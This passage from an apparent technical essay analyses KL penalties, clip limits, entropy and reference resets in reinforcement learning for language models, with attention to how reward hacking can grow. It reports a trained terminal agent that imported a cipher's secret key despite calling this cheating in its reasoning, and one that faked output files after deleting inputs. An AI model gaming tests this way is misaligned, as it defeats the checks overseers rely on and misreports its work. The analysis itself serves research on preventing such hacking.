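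The team left the lower limit alone because moving it further from 1 would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 36% to 38%. This gain is weak evidence for the technique, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the team added its changes one after another in a fixed order. Together, the changes raised the score from 30% to 50%. The largest late gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding prompts on which all responses passed or all failed.

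### Why DAPO removed the KL penalty

The paper justifies removing the penalty by contrasting two kinds of training. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from it, so the paper considers the restriction unnecessary. This shows at most that the penalty would hinder that learning, and large divergence is also what the penalty was meant to prevent.

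The paper's description of its rewards gives a better reason for dropping the penalty. DAPO avoids learned reward models because of reward hacking, and gives 1 for a matching final answer and −1 for anything else. It also uses a language model to rewrite the problems so that every answer is an integer, which leaves few parsing errors to exploit. Dropping the penalty is defensible for such a dataset, but the argument is much weaker for programming tasks, where a model can pass a test suite without solving the problem.

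### How each limit changes entropy

DAPO found the effect of the upper limit by experiment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive it, along with the opposite effect of the lower limit. For a token with probability π(token), let

s = −ln π(token) − H

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Since H is the average of −ln π(token), s is positive for tokens that are rarer than is typical in that context and negative for the common ones. For a small step of the natural policy gradient, an idealised version of the actual update, the change in entropy is proportional to

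E[A·s] + p·E[max(−A, 0)·s | below] − q·E[max(A, 0)·s | above]

Here A is the advantage, p is the probability that a token's ratio is below the lower limit, and q is the probability that it is above the upper one. The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping. Rewarding rare tokens spreads the distribution out, and rewarding common ones concentrates it. The second term comes from the lower limit, which cancels some reductions in probability. If the affected tokens are rare, entropy is higher than without clipping. The third term comes from the upper limit, which cancels some increases in probability. If the affected tokens are rare, entropy is lower than without clipping.

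If a coin flip decides each response's reward, the advantage is independent of the tokens and averages zero, so the first term vanishes and only the two clipping terms remain.

The signs of the other two terms depend on which tokens pass the limits. Pretrained models usually give most of the probability to a single token, often so much that its ratio can't reach the upper limit and only less likely tokens can exceed it. Park and colleagues prove that both limits then have the effects just described for a single update from one sampled token, if the top token is probable enough. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their condition requires that token to have a probability of about 98.7%.

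They measured how often one token dominates like this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions at the start of training and at 86% after 360 steps. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, the share before training was between 50% and 70%, depending on the benchmark. The proof therefore covers many positions, but mostly those where the model was nearly certain anyway, and most of the entropy is at the other positions.

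A direct test on Qwen2.5-3B is more convincing. The team ran one ordinary update, copied the full training state, and ran the second update from that state in four ways: with no clipping, with only the lower limit, with only the upper limit, and with both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch. In the second update, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. With equal margins, the upper limit's effect is more than twice as large, which explains why symmetric clipping reduces entropy overall.

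In longer runs with random rewards, symmetric clipping reduced entropy in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and a KL penalty with β = 0.001 didn't remove the effect of either clip limit. But entropy stayed constant to within 0.00006 nats in a network with random weights, whose next-token distribution is almost uniform.

With real rewards, entropy fell even when the team removed the upper limit, though more slowly, because learning to avoid wrong answers also concentrates the distribution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times in each of three settings and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

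| Clipping | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits (ε = 0.2) | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once but did not improve a typical attempt. It may also have made training less reliable. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the standard deviation of the 32-attempt score across the three runs rose from about 1 point to 11.

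Bringing the lower limit closer to 1 can also preserve entropy. Unlike raising the upper limit, this narrows the range of updates, so it should be more attractive to anyone worried about drift. However, in a grid of 15 settings on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a lower margin of 0.1 always made entropy explode, regardless of the upper margin, but one of 0.15 did not.

### Random rewards and already likely behaviour

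Clipping favours the initial model in one sense. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards and saw its accuracy on MATH-500 rise by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Before this training, the model already wrote Python-like code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions, and random rewards raised that share above 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

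Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias in clipping, which makes tokens that were already likely more likely. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average as long as its ratio stays within the limits. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, and below the lower limit it does the reverse. Their slides on *Spurious Rewards* (2025) give the example of a token with probability 0.85, whose ratio can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only bias it upwards.

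This favours the initial model's habits but doesn't keep the policy close to that model. By the rare-event inequality from the first section, going from 65% to 90% code reasoning requires a KL divergence of at least 0.17 nats, and a KL penalty would pull the share back towards 65%. The bias does work against rare behaviours, including exploits, as long as the reward is uninformative. Once an exploit earns reward consistently, the updates to its tokens no longer cancel out and their probabilities rise. Clipping only limits how far they rise in one round.

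Park and colleagues interpret the same results differently. Entropy fell in all three model families, so they suggest that random-reward training mainly makes models more deterministic, which in turn changes their reasoning. The two accounts are similar, since amplifying likely tokens generally lowers entropy. Neither account alone explains why only some models improve. A model improves only if the behaviour that becomes dominant is useful, as code reasoning apparently is for Qwen2.5-Math.

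If either account were complete, gains should disappear without clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping, using no KL penalty, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Runs without clipping often improved even though their entropy rose, so falling entropy can't be necessary for the gains. Entropy fell in the runs with clipping, and some of them got worse. A distilled Llama model also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150.

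Chen and colleagues also argue that the clipping bias is too small to matter. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments, because under random rewards the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while a bias pushes in the same direction each time and can accumulate over many updates.

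Their explanation is that random labels harm strong models less. If n of G responses to a prompt are correct, random rewards reduce the correct ones' total advantage by an expected n(G−n)/G, before normalisation. With 16 responses, this is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But correct rewards would have given them a total advantage of n(G−n)/G, so the expected signal under random rewards is zero. The formula may explain why strong models train more steadily on random rewards, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

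Findings from experiments without clipping also conflict. In the slides on *Spurious Rewards*, removing clipping made results more erratic and brought little or no average gain, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the paper's appendix contains occasional high-scoring runs. The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that Qwen2.5-Math improves with random rewards on mathematics prompts, but when the prompts come from WildChat, a broad collection of chatbot conversations, it barely improves on MATH and gets worse on another mathematics benchmark.

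Memorised test problems are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. The paper also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the models could not have seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites the test in its review of this debate, which it considers open.

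The accuracy gains are thus poor evidence about what clipping does. The fall in entropy under symmetric clipping is better supported, since Park's and Chen's teams both observed it under random rewards.

### When a higher limit helps

Clip-higher improves accuracy for some models but not others. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared pretrained versions of Qwen3 with aligned versions, which had further training after pretraining, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Raising the upper limit slowed the aligned models' loss of entropy and improved their accuracy. For the pretrained models, it hardly changed entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of the pretrained models' tokens, so a higher limit could make little difference to their training.

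DAPO reported a small benefit on a pretrained model. That model was much larger, and DAPO made 16 updates per sampling round, which gives ratios more time to reach a limit. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

The aligned 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose steadily as Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.32. The 8-billion-parameter model did best at 1.28. At 1.2, the words that triggered clipping were often connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. At 1.28, clipping was rarer and fell mostly on words such as "is" and "the".

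Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied longer runs without a KL penalty on an 8-billion-parameter model. They fitted a curve to accuracy as compute increased and estimated the ceiling at which it would level off. Most settings changed only how fast a run approached that ceiling, but the upper clip limit changed the ceiling. The ceiling rose as they raised the limit to an optimal range, then fell as they raised it further. They used an upper limit of 1.26 when they compared DAPO with other recipes.

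They got an even higher ceiling with CISPO, which caps the weight a token's ratio gives it in the update but never removes its gradient. CISPO therefore has no counterpart to the clip limit, and a token whose probability has already risen a long way can keep rising. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well. CISPO's advantage may depend on the rest of the recipe, however, because putting DAPO's objective back into their final recipe changed the ceiling by no more than their error margin of 0.02.

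Higher entropy was not a reliable sign of better training either. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the larger batch gave much better results.

Clip-higher may also only postpone entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of a series of training attempts, reports that clip-higher alone delayed collapse but did not prevent it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that entropy also collapsed when fixed limits were used to steer it up and down. ADAPO, from *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead adjusts the upper limit during training. It widens the margin by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and narrows it by 5% when entropy is above, keeping the limit between 1.2 and 1.32. This ties the policy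 to its starting point only through entropy, a single number that doesn't determine which tokens are likely.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, make the limits depend on each token's old probability q. Their upper limit on the ratio is

½ + ½√(1 + 4ε/q)

subject to a maximum of 10. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise fivefold, to 0.05, and one with probability 0.0001 can rise tenfold. This method also has no KL penalty. Trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 38.8% on AIME 2024, while GRPO and DAPO scored 32.1% and 31.6%, though it differed from them in more than its limits.

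### More room for rare tokens

Clip-higher limits drift less than symmetric clipping does. The only difference is that it lets the probabilities of rewarded tokens rise further, and the four questions have the same answers for both methods.

Some asymmetry is reasonable even for a trust region. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that limiting r − 1 − ln r, a common per-token estimate of KL divergence where r is the probability ratio, always lets r move further above 1 than below it. A lower limit of 0.8 corresponds to an upper limit of about 1.23, so DAPO's 1.28 is looser than this argument supports.

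Raising the upper limit increases the worst-case KL only moderately. If the probability ratio of every token in the vocabulary stayed within DAPO's limits, KL(π‖π_old) could reach about 275 nats over a 10,000-token response, compared with 200 for symmetric clipping.

Clip-higher gives tokens that are rare under the old policy more room to increase in probability. A KL penalty in the usual order is most sensitive to outputs that were rare under the initial model, and early in training these are largely the same tokens. Clip-higher depends only on the ratio and the advantage, so it treats the first token of an unusual proof and the first token of a command that deletes a failing test the same way, as long as both responses earn reward.

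Clip-higher does slow one kind of drift. Symmetric clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to do, and a higher upper limit preserves more of the initial model's variety. But entropy measures only the amount of variety, so a policy can keep its entropy while replacing honest alternatives with exploits. The direct effect of DAPO's change on a rewarded exploit is to let each token's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping removes its gradient.

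## How small updates add up over a training run

Clip limits apply to each sampling round separately. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token can become 20% more likely in one round and another 20% more likely in the next. After n rounds, it can be 1.2ⁿ times as likely as it was under the initial model, unless its probability reaches 1 first.

### How many rounds an exploit needs

Suppose the initial model gives probability 0.0001 to the token that begins an exploit. To reach 0.5, that probability has to rise by a factor of 5,000. If every round takes the token's ratio exactly to the limit of 1.2, this takes ln 5,000 / ln 1.2 rounds, or 47 after rounding up. Other limits give these counts:

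| Limit for one round | Rounds from 0.0001 to 0.5 | Rounds from one in a billion to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.2 (usual) | 47 | 110 |
| Ratio of 1.28 (DAPO) | 35 | 82 |
| Ratio of 11 (DeepSeek-R1, first stage) | 4 | 9 |
| Probability shift of 0.1 (DPPO) | 5 | 5 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training lasted about 650 sampling rounds. If the probability ratio is limited to 1.2 in each round, a token's log-probability can still rise by about 118 nats over the run, enough to take it from a probability of 10^(−51) to certainty. Clipping therefore doesn't rule out any worrying final policy in a run of this length.

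Under ratio clipping, the number of rounds needed to raise a rare token's probability to 0.5 grows with the logarithm of the token's rarity, and so does the KL divergence. Clipping therefore delays the change, whereas a KL penalty would lower the training objective as the divergence grew. DPPO doesn't impose this delay because it limits the shift in probability, so a one-in-a-billion token can reach 0.5 as fast as a one-in-ten-thousand token.

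These counts are rough because many updates stop short of the limit, while clipped ratios can overshoot it. An exploit may also depend on several moderately unlikely tokens instead of one rare one. Five tokens with a probability of 0.16 each have a joint probability of about 0.0001. If all five rise by 20% each round, the joint probability rises 2.5-fold per round and reaches 0.5 in 10 rounds.

Early on, sampling is probably a bigger obstacle to exploits than clipping, because the trainer can't reward an exploit that the model hasn't produced. An exploit with probability 0.0001 per response appears in about one round in 40 when each round has 256 responses, and in more than half of rounds with the 8,192 responses that DeepSeek used.

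Changes would accumulate in a similar way under an exact limit on how far the whole next-token distribution can move each round. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances from successive rounds can add up. With a limit of 0.1 per round, ten rounds can replace the distribution completely.

Clipping does slow the drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that a well-tuned PPO implementation makes KL divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly by limiting the policy's distance from a recent version of itself. Developers who are watching for problems then have more time to notice one and stop the run.

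Theory also supports the view that small steps can move a policy far from where it started. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that algorithms that hold the policy close to its most recent version can still reach nearly the highest possible reward. The proof covers a simplified class of models with fixed pretrained features. They see this result as an advantage, since a strong local restraint makes each step easier to solve without lowering the final reward. It also means the restraint doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

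### Random and consistent drift

How far a policy gets depends on whether its steps point in the same direction. For two policies that are close together,

KL ≈ ½ dᵀF d

where d is the difference between their parameters and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each parameter change affects the output probabilities. The divergence thus behaves like a squared length. Suppose each round moves the policy by δ nats from the old policy. If the directions are random, the cross terms between rounds average to zero, and the divergence from the initial model after n rounds is about nδ. If the direction is constant, the lengths add before squaring, and the divergence is about n²δ.

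With δ = 0.0001 nats, 200 rounds of updates add up to 0.02 nats if their directions are random and 4 nats if they all go in the same direction. Four nats is slightly more than the 3.9 needed to raise an exploit from one in ten thousand responses to half of them. Updates in random directions would take 40,000 rounds to reach 4 nats. These figures are only illustrative, because the approximation is accurate only for small divergences and F changes as the policy moves.

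Real updates mix the two kinds of movement, and a small consistent part soon dominates. Suppose the consistent part accounts for 1% of each round's δ and the random part for the other 99%. After 650 rounds, the random part has contributed about 640δ and the consistent part about 4,200δ.

A consistent reward error repeatedly pushes the policy in the same direction. If a test suite always accepts the same shortcut, every sample of that shortcut reinforces it, whereas a checker that misgrades answers at random mostly adds noise. An error that affects few responses but always favours the same behaviour can therefore move the policy further than much more frequent random errors. Correct rewards also push the policy in a consistent direction, so a large divergence from the initial model is not in itself a sign of reward hacking.

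### On-policy training and the nearest solution

These calculations show what the limits permit, but reinforcement learning also has some tendency of its own to stay near the initial model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this tendency to on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained. The paper compared GRPO, with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty, with fine-tuning on example responses. The experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can.

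Dozens of models were trained with each method, using different settings, to find the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older skills. With GRPO, scores on older benchmarks hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. Fine-tuning on examples reached similar scores on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence from the initial model, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment, a three-layer network classified handwritten digits as odd or even and was at risk of forgetting how to classify clothing. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), the figure Lambert quotes in the lecture on regularisation. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the weaker fit to noise in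 their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

This result uses KL(π_ref‖π), which has the opposite order to the usual KL penalty. That order is suitable for studying forgetting, but it is poor at detecting rare behaviours that have become common. In the toy experiment, the penalty's order predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93). Total variation had an R² of 0.80, and measures of how much the weights had changed had an R² of at most 0.58.

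Two further experiments support the explanation. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while one that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Learning from negative examples therefore doesn't explain GRPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. In the toy setting, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence preserved old skills even better than reinforcement learning, so forgetting seems to depend on how close the model stays to its starting point, whichever training method is used.

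Their Theorem 5.2 offers a reason why on-policy training stays close to the initial model. Under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training with pass/fail rewards converges to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref) among those the model can represent. If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the initial model with its failures filtered out. As β approaches zero, the optimal-policy formula from the first section gives the same result. So even in this ideal case, the implicit tendency to stay close is only as strong as a KL penalty with a vanishingly small coefficient.

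The theorem assumes that training is a series of exact projections, but plain gradient ascent can reach a different policy. For example, a prompt might have two correct answers, with initial probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and one wrong answer with probability 0.7. The always-correct policy closest to the initial one gives the correct answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. Gradient ascent on the model's output scores raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more likely correct answer eventually takes all the probability, at a divergence of 1.61 nats.

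### What closeness does and doesn't protect

Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues support the claim that dropping the KL penalty need not destroy a model's other skills. They used benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. None of these benchmarks tests for reward hacking, so any claim about how staying close to the starting model affects hacking is an inference.

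The tendency to find the nearest solution should help when the model can already earn the reward honestly. In the first section's example, honest solutions start out a thousand times as common as the exploit, so the closest always-passing policy uses the exploit in about 0.1% of responses. Plain gradient ascent would favour the honest solution even more. But if the exploit is the only response that passes, the closest always-passing policy uses it every time, and the tendency leads to the hack. It also leads to the hack when the initial model already exploits the checker more often than it solves the problem.

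Training can also make the best responses much less likely before it eventually converges on them. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model gives the best responses with a probability of at least one in six. Training with exact gradients then makes those responses exponentially unlikely, even as the average reward rises, because the policy first moves towards responses that are good but not the best. The policy can take exponentially many steps to recover.

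A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent the best responses from becoming very rare while the average reward rises. The penalty must be weak to permit a nearly optimal final policy, and in this example it has a significant effect only after the best responses have already become very rare. The example needs graded rewards, because with one prompt and a pass/fail reward, the average reward equals the probability of a passing response, so one can't fall while the other rises.

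Shenfeld and colleagues also did not study training on responses from older versions of the policy. Many current recipes for training agents use such responses because some tasks take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest would leave hardware idle.

### Drift and collapse without a penalty

Lambert shows curves from a GRPO run with β = 0 on OLMo-2-7B, starting from the pretrained model. Over about a million responses, the verifiable reward climbs while the KL divergence from the initial model "rises and then wanders". Lambert calls this a healthy shape.

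The KL curve fits an explanation in which updates share a direction while the model is still learning and then become noisier. Once the responses in most groups all pass or all fail, those groups provide little gradient, and the remaining gradient is less consistent. A single run can't confirm this explanation, and the shape of a KL curve doesn't show whether the model was learning mathematics or learning to fool the checker.

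Runs on longer tasks have been less stable. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 and no KL penalty to train agents that complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. The method raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%, but runs often collapsed after about 300 steps.

Lambert, one of the paper's authors, says in the lecture that the team tried a small KL penalty. It made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. He says the main problem was drift from the policy that generated the data, and that drift from the initial model mattered less. Agents took 20 or more turns per task, the policy could change partway through a response, and the generating and training programs computed slightly different probabilities. Instabilities grew when agents took more than 10 turns and were absent below 5.

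The changes that helped are consistent with this explanation. Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch between the two programs by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and they used groups of 32 responses instead of 8. They also made the agents' isolated environments more reliable, which mattered more than they expected. With that change, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

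The team also limited drift by releasing an early checkpoint. According to the model card, Ai2's *tmax 9b* (2026), the released model comes from step 200 of a 500-step run because that checkpoint scored highest on a smaller terminal benchmark. Choosing a checkpoint this way is a sensible safeguard against collapse, but it works against reward hacking only if hacking lowers the benchmark score.

Consistent reward errors can be common, as the TMax data show. Ivison and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the 14,601 tasks they had generated. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and that another 10.9% leaked the answer. The same model then repaired most of these tasks. Training on the repaired set gave a score of 65.6% on the smaller benchmark, compared with 59.8% for the original set. Ivison and colleagues think the score rose probably because the trained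 model relied less on shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol may have overstated the problem, but the higher score suggests that much of it was real.

A light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark runs still found two clear cases of hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the program's internals, even though it had described this as cheating in its reasoning. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholders with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The check included no comparison with a training run that used a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether a penalty would have prevented either case.

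*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from a KL penalty. Training on questions about spatial relations in videos easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented the collapse. For a reward with a range of 1, that coefficient implies a KL limit of 10,000 nats, which is too loose to explain the effect. More likely, the penalty pulled weakly but steadily against drift that earned no reward. Reversing such drift doesn't lower the reward, so even a tiny penalty can do it.

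Collapse can also start with very few tokens. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, traced abrupt failures in tool-using models to sudden rises in the probability of particular control tokens, the markers that give a tool call its structure. The models could no longer make valid calls, although they still had the underlying ability to use tools. As in the compounding example, a large change in a few probabilities was enough to change the whole model's behavior.

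### Recipes with and without a penalty in 2026

Recent recipes for agents mostly try to control drift from the sampling policy, which generated the data. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which leaves a smaller role for the KL penalty. But the original TMax data had weak tests, which is a reason for caution with terminal tasks.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, says its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". They kept DAPO's clip limits and added a mask for numerical mismatch, which removes a token's gradient if the training program gives the token less than half or more than twice the probability that the generating program gave it. The report also describes this stage as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, the clip limits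 had no effect.

For agent tasks, GLM-5 generated responses and trained at the same time, so one response could contain text from several versions of the policy. It computed the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when generated, and removed the token's gradient whenever that ratio was outside the limits. Unlike PPO's rule, this also discards updates that would correct tokens whose probabilities have moved the wrong way. GLM-5 also discarded responses begun under too old a version of the policy.

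According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to *Kimi K3* (2026) use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, and mask tokens whose log-ratio falls outside an interval. Huang and colleagues show that the objective used for earlier Kimi models nevertheless contains an implicit KL restraint. It fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the previous one to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. Unlike clipping, this can pull the policy back, but only towards its previous version.

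Not all leading developers have dropped the penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, kept a KL term but varied its strength by domain, using a weak penalty or none in some, such as mathematics. That seems better than using a single setting for everything, because reward quality differs so much between domains.

GLM-5's developers also brought back a pull towards earlier models at the end of training. Successive stages of reinforcement learning had gradually damaged skills from earlier ones, so they added a final stage of distillation, in which the finished models from previous stages act as teachers. The advantage of each token is

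A = ln( π_teacher(token) / π(token) )

This averages to −KL(π‖π_teacher) over the policy's own tokens, so the final stage in effect applies a KL penalty with no competing reward. It can restore skills that the policy has lost since a teacher was trained. However, several of the teachers had already been through reinforcement learning, and if one of them had learned an exploit, this stage would pull the policy towards the exploit too.

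## Resetting the reference policy

With reference resets, the trainer periodically replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then measures divergence from that copy instead of from the initial model. Each reset leaves the current policy unchanged but brings the measured divergence, and therefore the penalty, to zero until the policy moves again.

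The effect of the penalty depends on how often the reference is reset. If it is reset at every sampling round, the reference is the same as the old policy, and the penalty acts as a trust region that pulls the policy back towards where it started the round. If it is never reset, the penalty is the ordinary KL penalty with a fixed reference. Recipes in use reset the reference at intervals between these extremes.

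### ProRL and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 recipe, resets the reference policy to keep long reasoning runs from stalling. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that runs with a fixed reference stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective and suppresses the useful gradient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL resets the reference once the reward stagnates. ProRL also resets the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that shape each new step. It keeps the KL penalty throughout and combines it with clip-higher.

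The survey's gradient formula helps explain how the KL term can dominate the update. For each sampled token, GRPO's penalty adds β(y − 1) to the weight from the advantage, where y is the token's probability under the reference divided by its current probability. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0005, y is 1,000, and even with β = 0.001 the penalty has a weight of about 1, as large as a typical advantage. The policy rarely samples such a token, so these large gradients are occasional. The KL term also gains influence late in training, when the responses in most groups all pass or all fail and the reward supplies little gradient.

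For a token that has become more likely, y is between 0 and 1, so the penalty pushes its probability down with a weight of at most β. If only one response in a group of 16 passes, its normalised advantage is about 3.9, which is nearly 4,000 times the penalty's maximum weight against such a token at β = 0.001. GRPO's penalty thus resists the loss of old behaviours much more than the growth of new ones, but stopping an exploit requires resisting the new ones.

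*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reset schedule for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. Each step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. Each sampling round produced enough responses for 16 steps, so the reference was replaced every 25 rounds. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 reset intervals, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used the same reset interval for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1.

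In R1's second stage, DeepSeek added learned reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This limit suggests that DeepSeek didn't expect the KL penalty to do much to prevent hacking.

Zhang and colleagues, who corrected GRPO's KL estimate (see the first section), also update the reference policy periodically. They say in their slides that this lets the policy move meaningfully away from the initial checkpoint while still satisfying KL constraints. Their method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems, but they also changed the KL term and the clipping, so the gain can't be attributed to the resets.

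### Many strong phases can equal one weak penalty

The optimal-policy formula from the first section shows how much restraint the resets remove. Let π₀ be the initial model. If the first phase reaches its optimum, the policy is

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The second phase has π₁ as its reference, so its optimum is

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

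Every further phase adds another r(y)/β to the exponent. After k phases,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

A single KL penalty towards the initial model with coefficient β/k gives exactly this optimum, as Huang et al. and Ackermann et al. both derive. The upper bound on KL divergence from the initial model rises from the reward range divided by β to k times that.

Take the exploit from the first section, which has an initial probability of 0.0001 and earns a reward of 1 while every other response earns 0. With β = 0.2, a fixed reference holds it to 1.5% of responses however long training lasts. With resets, each completed phase multiplies the odds of the exploit by e⁵, or about 148:

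| Phases completed | Exploit probability | KL from the phase's reference (nats) | KL from the initial model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.36 | 9.2 |

Under a fixed reference, a policy that hacks 99.7% of the time would incur a penalty of 0.2 × 9.2, or 1.8, which is more than the reward it gains from the exploit. With resets, the penalties at the ends of the three phases are 0.01, 0.46 and 0.07, and each returns to zero at the next reset. The policy can therefore reach a hacking rate that the original objective would have ruled out, because the penalty in each phase never exceeds the reward gained in that phase.

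The third column also shows that the divergence training code naturally logs, which is the one it penalises, can mislead developers. At the end of the third phase, that figure is a reassuring 0.36 nats. Developers who reset the reference should keep the initial model and occasionally measure the policy's distance from it.

R1-Zero's 26 phases at β = 0.001 would correspond to a single penalty with a coefficient of about 0.00004. DeepSeek's resets removed almost no protection against this exploit, because the exploit already becomes practically certain at a coefficient of 0.001. Resets remove the most protection when the initial β is large enough to prevent an exploit.

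### Why real phases stop short

The equivalence holds only if every phase converges, and R1-Zero's phases can't have come close to converging. With β = 0.001 and a pass/fail reward, the optimum of one phase multiplies the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰⁰. GRPO loses almost all of its gradient long before that, because once only 0.1% of responses to a prompt fail, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 contain a failure. The formula also raises the odds of exploits that the policy never samples, which real training can't do.

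Huang and colleagues work out how closely each phase must approach its optimum for their convergence guarantee to hold. The remaining KL divergence has to be at most

1 / (64·C·T²·ln(eT))

where T is the number of phases and C is the number of samples the initial model needs, on average, to produce a best-scoring response. For 26 phases and C = 6, the tolerance is about a millionth of a nat. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, so training can succeed without it. But the paper does conclude that trainers should solve each phase more thoroughly than the one to four gradient steps that are common practice.

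So β/k describes how far the objective lets the policy move after k phases, but it is a poor guide to how far the policy will move in an actual run. When phases are short and β is tiny, the learning rate and the number of sampling rounds determine that distance, much as they would with no penalty.

Resets still affect drift that earns no reward. The spatial-reasoning runs in the previous section suggest that even a tiny β can reverse such drift. With a fixed reference, the penalty continues to counteract all of it. Each reset makes the drift accumulated so far part of the reference, so the penalty then discourages the policy from undoing it.

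### The case for a strong penalty that moves

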